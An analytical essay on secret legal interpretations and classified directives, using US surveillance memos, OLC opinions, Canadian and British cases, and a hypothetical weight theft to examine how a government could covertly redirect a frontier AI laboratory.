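# How secret emergency legal interpretations could redirect frontier AI after a security shock

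## What a secret legal interpretation is, and how it could redirect AI

A secret legal interpretation is a reading of a law that officials act on but the public cannot see, even though the text of the law is public. The best-known American examples are the confidential Justice Department memos on interrogation and surveillance that followed the attacks of September 2001. The same thing could happen with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Congress wrote most of the statutes that might reach a frontier developer (on exports, defense supplies and national emergencies) before such models existed, so how those statutes apply depends a good deal on how officials read them.

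A security shock would prompt the new reading. This is a sudden event, such as an attack, a theft of model weights or a dangerous new capability, that makes officials want new powers at once. Suppose that intruders copy the weights of a leading model. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer.) The government finds out on a Monday. By Thursday its lawyers have gone back to an old statute that lets a department stop firms from sending "technical data" abroad. For decades everyone took this to mean blueprints and manuals. In a classified opinion, the lawyers now conclude that the answers of a sufficiently capable model are technical data too, so opening a model to the public, which includes foreigners, amounts to sending technical data abroad. On Friday the government orders one laboratory to hold back its next model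 until it has removed certain abilities, and to tell nobody about the order. The laboratory tells the public only that the launch will slip by a few months for further testing.

The statute and the laboratory are invented. What happens to the product is an example of covert redirection, in which the state causes a developer to change what it builds, releases or supplies and does not disclose the change.

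### Secret readings, secret facts and secret orders

Many of the secrets in this story are facts rather than legal interpretations, such as how the intruders got in and which model they copied. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in Just Security's *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law* that a republic can tolerate more secrecy about facts than about law, because laws, unlike facts, can oblige and empower people. *The New Era of Secret Law*, a Brennan Center for Justice study (Goitein 2016), adds that law is more general than other government action and usually lasts longer. That seems right for the invented case, where the theft concerns one company and one week, but the new meaning of "technical data" would cover every developer in the country until somebody withdrew it.

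If the department had instead published its reading of "technical data" years earlier, it could still send the laboratory a secret order, but the order would rest on a public reading of the law. Rivals, customers and members of Congress would know that the department had this power, even if they didn't know it had used it, and they could have fought over it publicly before any order went out.

Or suppose nobody doubts that the statute reaches AI models, and the department privately decides to use it only against models above a certain size. That is an unpublished policy, because it determines when officials will use a power, not what the power covers. But the line between law and policy is unclear in practice. Goitein explains that American courts have generally drawn it by asking whether a pronouncement appears binding on its face or whether the agency applies it as if it were, a test she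 admits is somewhat circular. A size threshold that every official in the department must follow begins to look like a rule of law, even if the department calls it a policy.

An official can call a laboratory's chief executive and ask for a product delay as a favor without relying on any law or legal interpretation. The executive may feel unable to refuse but has no legal duty to agree. If the official adds that an order could follow, that warning relies on a legal interpretation, perhaps an unwritten one. Outsiders would see only a late product, whether the delay came from a favor or an order.

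### Who decides what the law means

Most legal questions in the US executive branch go first to the general counsel of the agency where they arise. Harder ones can go to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding on itself. The head of OLC advises the president and all executive agencies under authority delegated by the attorney general. According to the Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* web page, OLC typically receives questions that are especially complex and important, or on which two or more agencies disagree.

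OLC's opinions bind agencies even when no court has ruled, mostly because of hierarchy. OLC speaks for the attorney general, and an agency that loses an argument there can appeal within the government only to the attorney general or the president. The office calls its opinions "controlling" on questions of law within the executive branch, which in practice makes them the law for more than two million public servants, as The Contrarian's *Sunshine Week* points out. Officials also have a personal incentive to follow the opinions. Monroe, in *The Office of Legal Counsel*, thinks that an official who relies on one without malice will probably be protected from lawsuits even if it turns out to be wrong. Monroe also reports that, despite the general deference to OLC, the Office of the Solicitor General, which argues the government's cases before the Supreme Court, does not regard its opinions as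 definitive.

Courts can reject OLC's decisions, but only if someone knows enough to sue. Project On Government Oversight's *Justice Department's "Secret Law" Still Prevalent, Documents Show* quotes 2010 guidance by David Barron, then head of the office, who acknowledged that OLC often takes up new questions that courts are unlikely to resolve. Its advice on those questions, he wrote, "may effectively be the final word on the controlling law." Barron concluded that the office therefore had to give its best understanding of the law, even where that frustrated the administration, rather than argue for whatever an agency wanted to do.

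None of this binds a private company, and OLC has no authority even to advise private persons. In the invented case, the laboratory's legal duty, if it has one, comes from the statute and the order. The laboratory may never see the opinion behind the order, in which case its lawyers would have to decide whether to contest a legal theory they had not read.

Later opinions can also build on earlier ones that remain secret. History News Network's *Shedding light on secret laws governing presidential power* gives the example of a published 2014 opinion that allowed President Obama to order airstrikes against the Islamic State without Congress. The opinion relied in part on the 1983 invasion of Grenada, but what OLC told President Reagan about the lawfulness of that invasion, if it told him anything, is still not public. Senator Charles Grassley complained in 2012 that the office could prop up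 a weak public opinion by citing earlier memos that outsiders could not check. A secret reading of an export statute might likewise become a basis for later opinions before anyone outside government knew it existed.

### Two ways to keep an opinion private

The first way is classification, the system by which officials restrict information they judge would harm national security if released. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, exempts properly classified material. Goitein found that at least a fifth of the opinions OLC issued between 1998 and 2013 were classified. When the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, asked for a list of opinions up to March 2017, the list it received included no classified opinions, and OLC did not indicate in its cover letter whether any existed.

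Legal privilege can keep an opinion secret even when it contains no sensitive facts. Another FOIA exemption covers confidential advice between lawyer and client, along with the internal deliberations that come before a decision. OLC has used it heavily for unclassified opinions. Its lists included 535 of these from January 1998 to March 2017, and by the watchdog's count it had blacked out the titles and dates of 215. The privilege has a serious purpose, since officials may stop asking for advice if they expect their lawyers' doubts to become public. The counterargument is that a final opinion is no longer deliberation, because agencies have to follow it. The case for secrecy therefore depends largely on whether an opinion counts as deliberation or as law. Donohue's *(S//REL) (Dys)functional Secrecy and the Law* weighs the purposes of secrecy separately in those two settings, and an OLC opinion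 belongs partly to each.

The two protections also expire at different times. In 2016 Congress limited the privilege for deliberations to 25 years, but as Politico's *The Justice Department Can't Keep Its Own Law Secret Forever* notes, classified passages can stay secret for longer. Disclosure after 25 years or more would do little to help an AI developer releasing a model this year.

Within these limits, OLC chooses what to publish after consulting the agencies that asked for the advice. Publication has been uneven. In January 2026, the Department of Justice posted a three-week-old opinion on a proposed military operation in Venezuela. Later that year, The Contrarian objected that the legal justification for the war in Iran was still being withheld. An August 2020 opinion on the use of emails hacked by a foreign adversary did not appear online until years later, when the department prepared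 the bound volume for 2020.

Rudesill calls secrecy shallow when the public knows that a secret exists but not what it contains, and deep when the public does not know that it exists. A blacked-out title on a list is a shallow secret, while a classified opinion that appears on no list is a deep one. Rudesill argues that only the executive branch can make deeply secret law, because Congress and the surveillance court leave some public sign when they create secret law. The opinion in the invented case is a deep secret.

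### Three definitions of secret law

Scholars usually write about "secret law", a broader category that they define in different ways. Some people reject the phrase altogether. The Federation of American Scientists reported that one view at a 2008 Senate hearing was that "there is no such thing". Officials are not free to ignore a lawyer's opinion, which weakens that view, but its appeal is understandable because the opinion is on its face only advice about a statute that Congress has already published.

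Rudesill uses "secret law" as a neutral term for "legal authorities that require compliance that are classified or otherwise unpublished." The definition covers OLC opinions, presidential directives, agency handbooks, and the classified annexes that Congress has given legal force in its annual defense and intelligence bills.

Goitein adds requirements for what counts as law. Officials must treat a pronouncement as binding, and it must set a standard for future conduct rather than order a single action. She considers a law secret if the government withholds it from the public, even if some members of Congress have read it. She reasons that legislators have little to gain from fights with the executive that their voters will never hear about.

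*The Depiction of Unwritten Law* (Nelson 2016) quotes the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who described OLC's interrogation opinions as "functional amendments" to what Congress had enacted, at least where the executive enforced it. Congress had not changed the wording, but the statute now permitted officials to do things it had seemed to forbid. According to *Secret Law Revisited* (Nelson 2019), Kutz wants to group together laws that are hard to reconcile with a duty to obey because the government knows something about them that its citizens do not. His category therefore includes "low-salience" law, which is public but so obscure that hardly anyone knows of it. Nelson objects that obscure law is neither secret nor necessarily a problem.

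These definitions give different results in the invented case. The order to the laboratory requires compliance and is unpublished, so the order itself is arguably secret law under Rudesill's definition. It probably isn't under Goitein's, because it tells one company to do one thing, though the interpretation of "technical data" behind it clearly is. If the department had published that interpretation in a technical notice that no one outside the trade read, it would be public under both definitions, but Kutz would still have grounds to object.

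A secret legal interpretation is narrower than secret law on any of these accounts. It is a hidden official reading of a law, which excludes secret orders, classified annexes and obscure notices. The term applies even if the reading is correct and a court that saw it would fully agree.

### The five premises

We can imagine a secret legal interpretation redirecting an AI laboratory without expecting it to happen. The case for expecting covert redirection that goes undetected rests on five premises.

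1. After a security shock, governments read their existing powers more broadly. The claim concerns old statutes, and would be beside the point if Congress simply passed a new one in public.
2. Such readings can bind while they stay hidden. Officials must be able to act on a reading, and companies must come under real legal duties because of it, without anyone publishing it.
3. Officials can read existing powers to reach frontier AI. The words of some statute have to stretch to models, to weights or to compute (the chips and data centers used to train and run models). The June 2026 order to the AI developer Anthropic bears on this premise.
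4. Companies would comply and stay silent. A developer could instead sue, leak, or explain to its customers why the product was late.
5. Outsiders would not learn of it in time to contest it. Discovery ten years later is compatible with this premise, and discovery within a month probably is not.

The argument needs all five premises, so it may well be less likely to hold than even the weakest of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all five would be true only about a third of the time. They are probably not independent, since a shock serious enough to produce a bold legal reading might also make companies more willing to keep quiet about it. The consequences also depend on which premise fails. If the third is false, there is no legal power to hide, and the government must go to Congress or ask for voluntary cooperation. If only the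 fifth is false, the redirection still happens, but journalists, legislators or a court have a chance to challenge it while the model still matters.

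## Secret legal opinions after security crises

The first two premises are that governments read old powers more broadly after a shock and that these readings can be binding while secret. Both are claims about how officials behave, so past crises can test them. The record mostly supports them, but it also includes a secret court that ruled against the government and a campaign of killing that did not follow a sudden shock.

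### Warrantless surveillance, 2001 to 2004

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires officials to get an order from a special court, which meets in secret, before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. Congress called FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of such surveillance. On October 4, 2001, President Bush nevertheless authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails without court orders, and to collect call and email records in bulk. The program's code name was STELLAR WIND.

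John Yoo, a deputy in OLC, signed the legal opinion on November 2, four weeks after the program it approved began. According to a review by the Justice Department's inspector general (2020), Yoo added in a classified memo of February 2002 that Congress had not clearly stated in FISA that it meant to restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless surveillance for national security. He concluded that FISA therefore did not apply when the president acted as commander in chief. This conclusion is strange because the statute contains the words "exclusive means".

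Few people could have told Yoo this, because he was the only OLC lawyer with access to the program, his own superior did not know of it, and the NSA's lawyers could not read the opinion their agency relied on. Five inspectors general later criticized the OLC memos in a joint report, as the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) recounts.

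Yoo left in 2003. His successors, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, read the memos and disagreed with them. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the program again. On March 10 two White House officials went to Attorney General John Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, and he refused. Bush renewed the program the next day without the department's certification. Ashcroft's deputy, James Comey, and the director of the FBI prepared to resign, and Bush then agreed to changes.

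Goldsmith then wrote a new 108-page opinion. It rested mainly on the resolution in which Congress had authorized force against those responsible for September 11, but it also kept the argument from presidential power. The news report *Bush-era memos* (2014) quotes a passage in which he called congressional efforts to stop the interceptions "an unconstitutional encroachment on the commander in chief's power". The revolt therefore changed the main legal argument but left most of the program running. The bulk collection of email records stopped only until July 2004, when the surveillance court secretly approved it under a different statute.

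The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. *DOJ Declassifies Memos On Domestic Surveillance Program* (Danzer, 2014) reports that heavily redacted versions of the legal opinions appeared in 2011, after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, and that a fuller text of Goldsmith's opinion followed in September 2014. The first release blacked out even the date of the 2004 changes. *Working Thread on Illegal Wiretap Memo*, a post on the blog emptywheel, suggests that the department may have wanted to hide how long the program had run on Bush's authorization alone.

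### What "relevant" meant

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, as Congress amended it in early 2006, let the FBI obtain business records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant to an authorized investigation" of terrorism or espionage. An ordinary reader would take that to mean records with some link to a suspect. On May 24, 2006, the surveillance court ordered phone companies to hand over the records of nearly all their customers' calls, every day. The orders covered numbers, times and durations but not what anyone said. The government argued that the complete set of records was relevant because analysts could find a suspect's unknown contacts only by searching all of it.

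The NSA had already been collecting these records under STELLAR WIND. According to a draft history by the agency's inspector general, the collection moved to a court order because one of the phone companies grew uneasy after the Times story and wanted the government to compel it. This is important for premise 2 because, once the court signed the order, the companies were legally required to hand over the records and keep silent, under an interpretation of the law that their customers could not see.

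Congress was only partly informed. The intelligence committees received briefings, and the Justice Department prepared classified papers for other members before the 2010 and 2011 votes to renew section 215. The House committee did not pass on the 2011 paper to the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden, who had read the secret material but could not describe it publicly, warned in May 2011, on the day Congress renewed the section, that when Americans discovered how their government had interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry".

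The program became public on June 5, 2013, when the Guardian published one of the orders, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. That August, seven years after the first order, a surveillance court judge wrote the first full explanation of why the statute allowed the program.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that section 215 did not permit the bulk collection of phone records. The judges reasoned that the word "relevant" would limit nothing if it covered everything that might one day be useful. They also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the government's reading by renewing the statute, since legislators cannot ratify an interpretation that many of them have never heard of. Congress ended the bulk collection a month later in the USA Freedom Act, which requires the government to request records by a specific term, such as a phone number.

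The reading was plausible enough to persuade judges. More than a dozen judges of the surveillance court had renewed the orders, and a federal trial judge who heard both sides upheld the program in December 2013. The secrecy was harmful because it delayed for seven years an argument that the government then lost.

### Which companies count as communications providers

In the next case, the courts rejected the government's interpretation. Section 702 of FISA lets the government compel an "electronic communication service provider" to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. At the time, the definition covered phone companies, email services and similar services, along with any other "communication service provider" that had access to messages in transit or in storage. Sometime before 2022, the government served a directive on a company that did not think the definition covered it.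 The company challenged the directive in the surveillance court and won in 2022, then won again on appeal in 2023. The public saw both rulings later in 2023, with the company's name and line of business redacted. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that the dispute concerned a data center for cloud computing.

The government then asked Congress to change the wording. An April 2024 amendment dropped the requirement that the company provide a *communication* service. The law now covers any service provider with access to equipment "that is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, with exceptions for hotels, homes, restaurants and some other places. Read literally, this covers most data centers, including those that train and run AI models, and it might also cover the firms that maintain the servers.

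The Justice Department promised senators that it would apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case. That type remained classified. The Senate Intelligence Committee tried later in 2024 to put this limit into law, but the final defense bill left it out. The public statute is therefore very broad, and the limit on its use is a promise whose content outsiders cannot check. The same amendment extended section 702 only to April 20, 2026, so the definition became part of the fight over renewing the whole program.

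This is mixed evidence for premise 1. Officials tried a broad reading in secret, but a company's willingness to litigate led a secret court to reject it. The power at stake is also modest from an AI developer's point of view. Section 702 lets the government demand messages and technical help in getting them, but not tell a laboratory which model to build.

### Canada's privileged opinion

Governments outside the United States also keep legal interpretations secret. In February 2022, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency under Canada's Emergencies Act while truckers and other protesters were occupying central Ottawa and blocking border crossings. Such a declaration requires a threat to the security of Canada, as defined in an older statute on the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The relevant part of that definition refers to "serious violence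 against persons or property" for a political, religious or ideological objective.

CSIS had concluded that the protests did not meet its definition. Its director, David Vigneault, told a public inquiry that he had supported the declaration anyway, after learning of the Justice Department's view that the same words had a broader meaning under the Emergencies Act. Cabinet relied on that view. The government withheld the underlying legal opinion as privileged, and the justice minister maintained that position when questioned at the inquiry in November 2022.

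Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, reluctantly concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, and he regretted not seeing the advice. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, holding the declaration unreasonable and some of the measures unconstitutional. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the result in January 2026.

Neither court needed the missing opinion. The declaration and the orders under it, including one that required banks to freeze protesters' accounts, were public, so opponents knew what to challenge and could make their own arguments about the statute's wording. A secret opinion does much less damage when the order based on it is public. Even so, the appeal ruling came almost four years after the nine-day emergency.

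### Boat strikes and Venezuela

The Trump administration's recent opinions concern the constitutional power to use force more than the wording of any one statute. No attack prompted them. On July 25, 2025, President Trump directed the military to use force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorists. The first lethal strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs came on September 2. OLC issued its memo on September 5, according to Judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026). As in 2001, the formal opinion is dated after the action began, although lawyers may have given their advice earlier.

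The memo reportedly treats the strikes as lawful acts in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The Intercept (2025) reported that senior military and civilian lawyers had been questioning whether the strikes would be legal, and that OLC promised legal immunity to those involved. An opinion that promises immunity can bind in practice even though it orders no one to act, because it removes the most personal reason for refusing an order, the risk of prosecution.

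At a Senate hearing in October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi would not confirm that the memo existed, but a nominee for Army general counsel acknowledged it at another hearing the same day, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes* (2025). Members of Congress and their staff could read the memo from mid-November. After reading it, one senator said it was broad enough to authorize "just about anything", as quoted in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. In July 2026, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche told a senator that the head of OLC had explained the reasoning to the committee several times, which he called "extraordinarily transparent", according to testimony that the ACLU (2026) sent to the court.

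The lawsuit over the memo has produced the clearest judicial support for premise 2. Engelmayer ruled on September 30, 2026, that the Defense Department had adopted the memo as its "working law", meaning it treated the memo as the effective law governing the strikes. An agency that does this loses the ordinary privileges for legal advice and internal deliberation.

The government may still be able to rely on the presidential communications privilege, which protects advice that stays within the president's inner circle. Engelmayer held that this privilege could cover the whole memo unless officials had shared it more widely for other purposes. He ordered the government to tell him, privately if it wished, who had read the memo and why. The government asked him to reconsider, and on October 27 he called each of its arguments baseless. On November 20 the ACLU argued that the government's latest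 filings showed the privilege did not apply (Kalmbacher, 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*). The memo was still secret then, and the strikes had killed about 234 people.

This ruling is less helpful to an AI developer than it looks. Many people have to read the legal basis for a military campaign, and each extra reader weakens the claim to privilege. An opinion supporting one order to one laboratory might need only a handful of readers, all close to the president.

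The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) dated its Venezuela opinion December 23, 2025, eleven days before American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. On January 6, The New York Times revealed that the opinion existed, and the Justice Department released it a week later. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) described the text as heavily redacted. The released version still included the central claim that the operation would not amount to "war in a constitutional sense", so the president did not need congressional approval.

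Even partial publication let critics challenge the Venezuela opinion. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* cited its admission that American intelligence agencies had trouble corroborating reports that Maduro personally directed drug trafficking. It also objected to how OLC had used its own precedents. The office had approved ground troops in Haiti partly because no bombardment preceded them, and airstrikes in Libya partly because no ground troops were to follow, but in Venezuela it approved airstrikes and ground troops together. Nobody can yet make this kind of objection to the boat-strike memo.

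But the published opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), relies on earlier legal advice. Its lawyers "adopt rather than repeat" the analysis in earlier advice on the campaign against the cartels. They also rely on a 1989 opinion by William Barr, then head of the office, on arrests abroad that violate international law. Barr had refused to give Congress the full text when he wrote it. Relying on that secret opinion 36 years later is an example of the habit Senator Grassley complained of.

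### "An executive order cannot limit a President"

A secret legal interpretation can also weaken a published commitment. On December 7, 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island read on the Senate floor three propositions that he had copied from classified OLC opinions and persuaded the administration to declassify. The first was "An executive order cannot limit a President." Under this view, a president did not have to issue a new order before departing from an old one. emptywheel's *Whitehouse Reveals Smoking Gun of White House Claiming Not to Be Bound* quotes the speech's explanation that a president who departed from an order had "instead modified or waived it".

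An executive order is a president's instruction to subordinates, and any president can revoke one quickly. But if a president can waive an order without telling anyone, its published wording stays the same and the public goes on relying on a rule that no longer holds.

Whitehouse was referring to a rule in Executive Order 12333 that required the attorney general to find probable cause before intelligence agencies spied on an American abroad. No statute required this at the time, so under OLC's view, he said, "nothing" legally prevented the president from wiretapping Americans who traveled abroad. Congress put the protection into statute the following summer.

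In *Misdirected Outrage* (2007), Marty Lederman, a former OLC lawyer, responded to the speech and objected to much of Whitehouse's anger. But the proposition about executive orders troubled him most, according to emptywheel's *Whan All Executive Orders Turn to Pixie Dust* (2007). When the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) requested the opinion, OLC withheld all of it as classified, according to FAS's *Secrecy Reigns at the DoJ Office of Legal Counsel*. A general theory of executive orders seems unlikely to contain any military secret.

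The same order bans assassination, and Lederman thinks the boat strikes violate that ban, according to Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*. If OLC still holds the view that Whitehouse disclosed, a president who ordered a killing that the ban covers would have waived the ban rather than violated it. AI companies would face a similar problem if a president signed an order promising that government review of new models will stay voluntary. They would know the policy on the day of signing but could not be sure that it still applied a year later. A promise in a department's letter, like the one about data centers, gives them even less assurance.

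### Lawyers who refused and opinions that OLC withdrew

Comey and Goldsmith risked their jobs over a program that almost nobody outside the government knew about, so they could expect no public credit. Steven Bradbury, who ran OLC at the end of the Bush administration, corrected several of Yoo's opinions. In October 2008, he wrote a memo about Yoo's opinion of October 23, 2001, which argued that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches did not apply to military operations against terrorists inside the United States. In Office of Legal Counsel's *Status of Certain OLC Opinions* (2009), dated five days before Bush left office, Bradbury recorded that several propositions from 2001 to 2003, including the February 2002 reading of FISA, did not reflect the office's current views.

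Defenders of OLC can fairly point out that no court or journalist forced these particular corrections, but the corrections were slow. The opinion on domestic military force stood for almost seven years, and the public learned of its rejection only on March 2, 2009, when the new administration released nine of the secret documents. In late 2008, outsiders had no way to know that the opinion existed, let alone whether it was in force. Other old opinions remain, and Senator Dick Durbin has asked the attorney general to consider rescinding several on war powers, including a 2020 memo on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani that is still heavily redacted.

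### How long the secrets lasted

The delays below are measured from the date of each legal interpretation. The public usually learned that something existed well before it could read the reasoning, so the table gives a separate delay for each.

| Secret reading | Date adopted | Public learned of the reading or the program | Public could read the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military may act against terrorists inside the US | October 2001 | Not counted separately | March 2009 (over 7 years) |
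| FISA does not bar warrantless surveillance (Yoo) | November 2001 | December 2005 (4 years) | 2011, heavily redacted (over 9 years) |
| Goldsmith's replacement opinion | May 2004 | December 2005 (19 months) | 2011, heavily redacted; fuller text in September 2014 (10 years) |
| All phone records are "relevant" | May 2006 | June 2013 (7 years) | September 2013 (over 7 years) |
| The government may kill a US citizen in al-Qaeda abroad | July 2010 | October 2011 (15 months) | June 2014, redacted (almost 4 years) |
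| A data center company is not a communications provider | 2022 | 2023 (about a year) | 2023, redacted (about a year) |
| Canada's protests meet the Emergencies Act test | February 2022 | 2022 (within months) | Withheld through the January 2026 appeal ruling |
| Boat strikes are lawful | September 2025 | October 2025 (a month) | Still secret in late November 2026 (over 14 months) |
| Seizing Maduro is not "war" | December 2025 | January 2026 (2 weeks) | January 2026, redacted (3 weeks) |

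The recent delays are shorter, but this may be mainly because the actions were visible, rather than because of greater openness. When a boat is burned or a president is captured, reporters immediately ask what made it legal. Outsiders are much less likely to notice a phone company copying its records or a laboratory quietly dropping a capability from its next model. The surveillance cases are therefore probably the better guide to how long a secret legal interpretation about AI could stay hidden.

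More seriously, the table can include only secrets that came out. It would omit a reading that officials adopted in 2003 and still conceal, even though that reading would have the longest delay of all. The true average is therefore likely longer than these figures suggest, by an amount that nobody outside government can calculate. The table also can't show how common such readings are, because nobody has a full count of the opinions that officials acted on.

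One partial list is an index of classified opinions from 1974 to 2021, which OLC compiled and the Knight First Amendment Institute published. It omits opinions classified above Top Secret, including those under special codewords. The STELLAR WIND opinions carried a codeword, so an index of this kind may miss the opinions that matter most here.

Sometimes the public learns the title of a secret opinion but not its reasoning. In 2003 Yoo wrote an opinion on "common commercial services" that Wyden spent years urging the government to withdraw. By 2016 the Justice Department had confirmed that at least one agency had acted consistently with it, according to emptywheel's *DOJ Confirms One or More Agencies Acted Consistent with John Yoo's* (2016). Companies that sold such services to the government then knew that a secret interpretation concerned their business, but had to guess what it allowed.

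## Classified directives and secret orders to companies

A classified directive is a written instruction from a president or minister, with some or all of its text kept secret. It differs from a legal opinion, in which a government lawyer explains what the law allows. Bush's authorization of warrantless wiretapping, for example, was a directive, while Yoo's memo defending it was an opinion. A directive usually depends on some reading of the law, which may be secret too.

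### Which presidential directives the public can read

American presidents give written instructions under many names. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* explains that executive orders and proclamations are the best known, largely because the government has long published them in the Federal Register, its official daily journal. The law requires this, but it exempts orders that lack "general applicability and legal effect" and orders that bind only federal agencies and their staff. A president could therefore keep an order to the NSA out of the Register. An order to a single company might also be exempt because it lacks general applicability.

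National security directives are a separate series, which most presidents rename. George W. Bush issued "national security presidential directives" and Obama "presidential policy directives". According to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*, a web page by the privacy group EPIC, these directives have the same legal effect as executive orders and stay in force under a new president unless replaced. But no law requires the president to publish them, and many are highly classified. Bush signed one on computer security in January 2008, and the public could not read it until 2014, after EPIC had sued for it.

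Presidents can publish these directives. OLC advised in 2000 that any directive can go in the Federal Register, whatever its title. FAS's *Trump Broadcasts His National Security Directives* called it very unusual for President Trump's first White House to publish its early directives there. NSPM-11, a more recent directive in the series, has a classified addendum.

### Orders drafted in advance for a catastrophe

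Since the 1950s, the White House has kept draft orders, called presidential emergency action documents, ready for the president to sign after a disaster such as a nuclear attack. Public estimates put their number between 50 and 60.

Most of what we know about the contents of these orders comes from the early Cold War. According to the Brennan Center, drafts from the 1960s would have let the president detain "dangerous persons", suspend the right to challenge detention in court, censor the news and stop international travel. The center's list of known subjects also includes an order suspending production of the Federal Register, the main place where the public could have read the other orders.

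Later records show that the drafts exist but seldom show what they would do. Vice's *Emergency Action Documents Show How the White House Plans for Apocalypse* reported that the Brennan Center had obtained about 500 pages, while archivists withheld 6,000 more as classified. The George W. Bush Library's *PEADS (Presidential Emergency Action Documents)* (2022) includes an inventory of withheld papers, including a chart of the documents' status dated July 8, 2008. Another inventory from the library lists two draft executive orders, two and three pages long, labeled only D-701 and D-501. The New American, summarizing a New York Times report, wrote that Bush's lawyers revised the drafts after September 11 and focused partly on a law that lets the president shut down or take over communications.

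No president has published any of these drafts, and administrations of both parties have kept them from Congress. The Bush inventories mark the drafts as classified and, in most cases, also as confidential advice to the president. No president is known to have signed one, so no one can show the harm needed to sue over it.

An unsigned emergency order binds nobody and can fairly be treated as deliberation rather than law, but the lawyer who drafts it still has to decide what the president's powers cover. A broad reading of those powers may therefore exist before the shock, which complicates premise 1. The lawyers in the invented case needed four days to reinterpret "technical data", whereas a prepared order could be ready for signature within an hour. It is unknown whether any current draft covers AI models or data centers.

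### Britain's bulk data directions

Section 94 of Britain's Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give telecommunications companies directions that appeared necessary for national security. If the minister thought disclosure would harm national security, he did not have to show the direction to Parliament and could forbid the company to reveal it. The section did not mention bulk data.

From the late 1990s, ministers nevertheless used it to make phone and internet companies hand over communications data in bulk to GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. MI5, the domestic security service, later got it too. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2016), a court that hears complaints about surveillance, described the data as the "who, when, where and how" of phone and internet use. The data could include a phone's location, but not what anyone said or wrote.

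The campaign group Privacy International had sued in June 2015 over other large datasets and added section 94 to its claim that September. The government officially acknowledged, or "avowed", the collection on November 4, 2015, when it published a draft of a new surveillance law.

In October 2016 the tribunal upheld the government's secret reading of section 94, finding the wording broad enough to permit the collection. But it also held that the practice had violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights until the government publicly acknowledged it, partly because the public could not have foreseen such a use of the power while it was secret. The tribunal found that the practice complied with the Convention after that acknowledgment.

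In 2018 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that many of the section 94 directions given between 2001 and 2012 were unlawful because the foreign secretary had left GCHQ to decide what data to demand. The tribunal had also asked the European Union's highest court whether the collection was compatible with EU law, and in October 2020 that court ruled that governments could not require companies to hand over such data indiscriminately, even for national security. In *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors*, Singh (2021) applied the ruling and declared section 94 incompatible with EU law.

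By then Parliament had replaced section 94 with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The agencies kept some of the old data, and the UK government's *Handling Arrangements* require them to treat it as if they had obtained it with a warrant under the new Act.

This is strong evidence for premises 2 and 4, since the companies complied for about 17 years and none is known to have objected publicly. It is weaker evidence for premise 1, because GCHQ's collection started before the September 2001 attacks.

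### The British notice to Apple

The 2016 Act also created the technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that a notice requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help when officials later bring a warrant, but does not itself authorize surveillance. The operator may have to be able to remove encryption that it applied itself. It can ask the minister to review the notice and, as a last step, appeal to the tribunal. It must not disclose that the notice exists without the minister's permission.

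In January 2025, according to the Washington Post, the British home secretary served Apple with a technical capability notice concerning Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting encrypts backups, photos and notes in iCloud so that only the user's own devices hold the keys, and Apple cannot read the data even under a court order. The notice reportedly required access to the accounts of users anywhere in the world.

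The Post published the story on February 7, citing a former White House security adviser among its sources. The Times of London then reported that Home Office sources had confirmed it. Apple stopped letting new British users turn the setting on at 3pm on February 21, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Apple pulls end-to-end encryption in Britain*. On its support page, Apple wrote that it was "deeply disappointed" and could "no longer offer" the feature in the United Kingdom, but it did not mention any notice. It said it could not turn the setting off for existing users, who would have to do so themselves. Apple had set no deadline for them by late November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

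Apple also challenged the notice in the tribunal. The government first asked for an order keeping the existence of the case secret, and on March 5 it asked the tribunal not to list the hearing publicly. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Singh and Johnson (2025) called a completely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step" and refused the request. The tribunal's website listed the March 14 hearing with a case number and the judges' names but did not name the parties. By then the Financial Times had reported that Apple was suing. On April 7 the judges allowed publication of the parties' names and the subject of the case, although they accepted that they had to defer to the minister's view of national security unless it was irrational or legally flawed.

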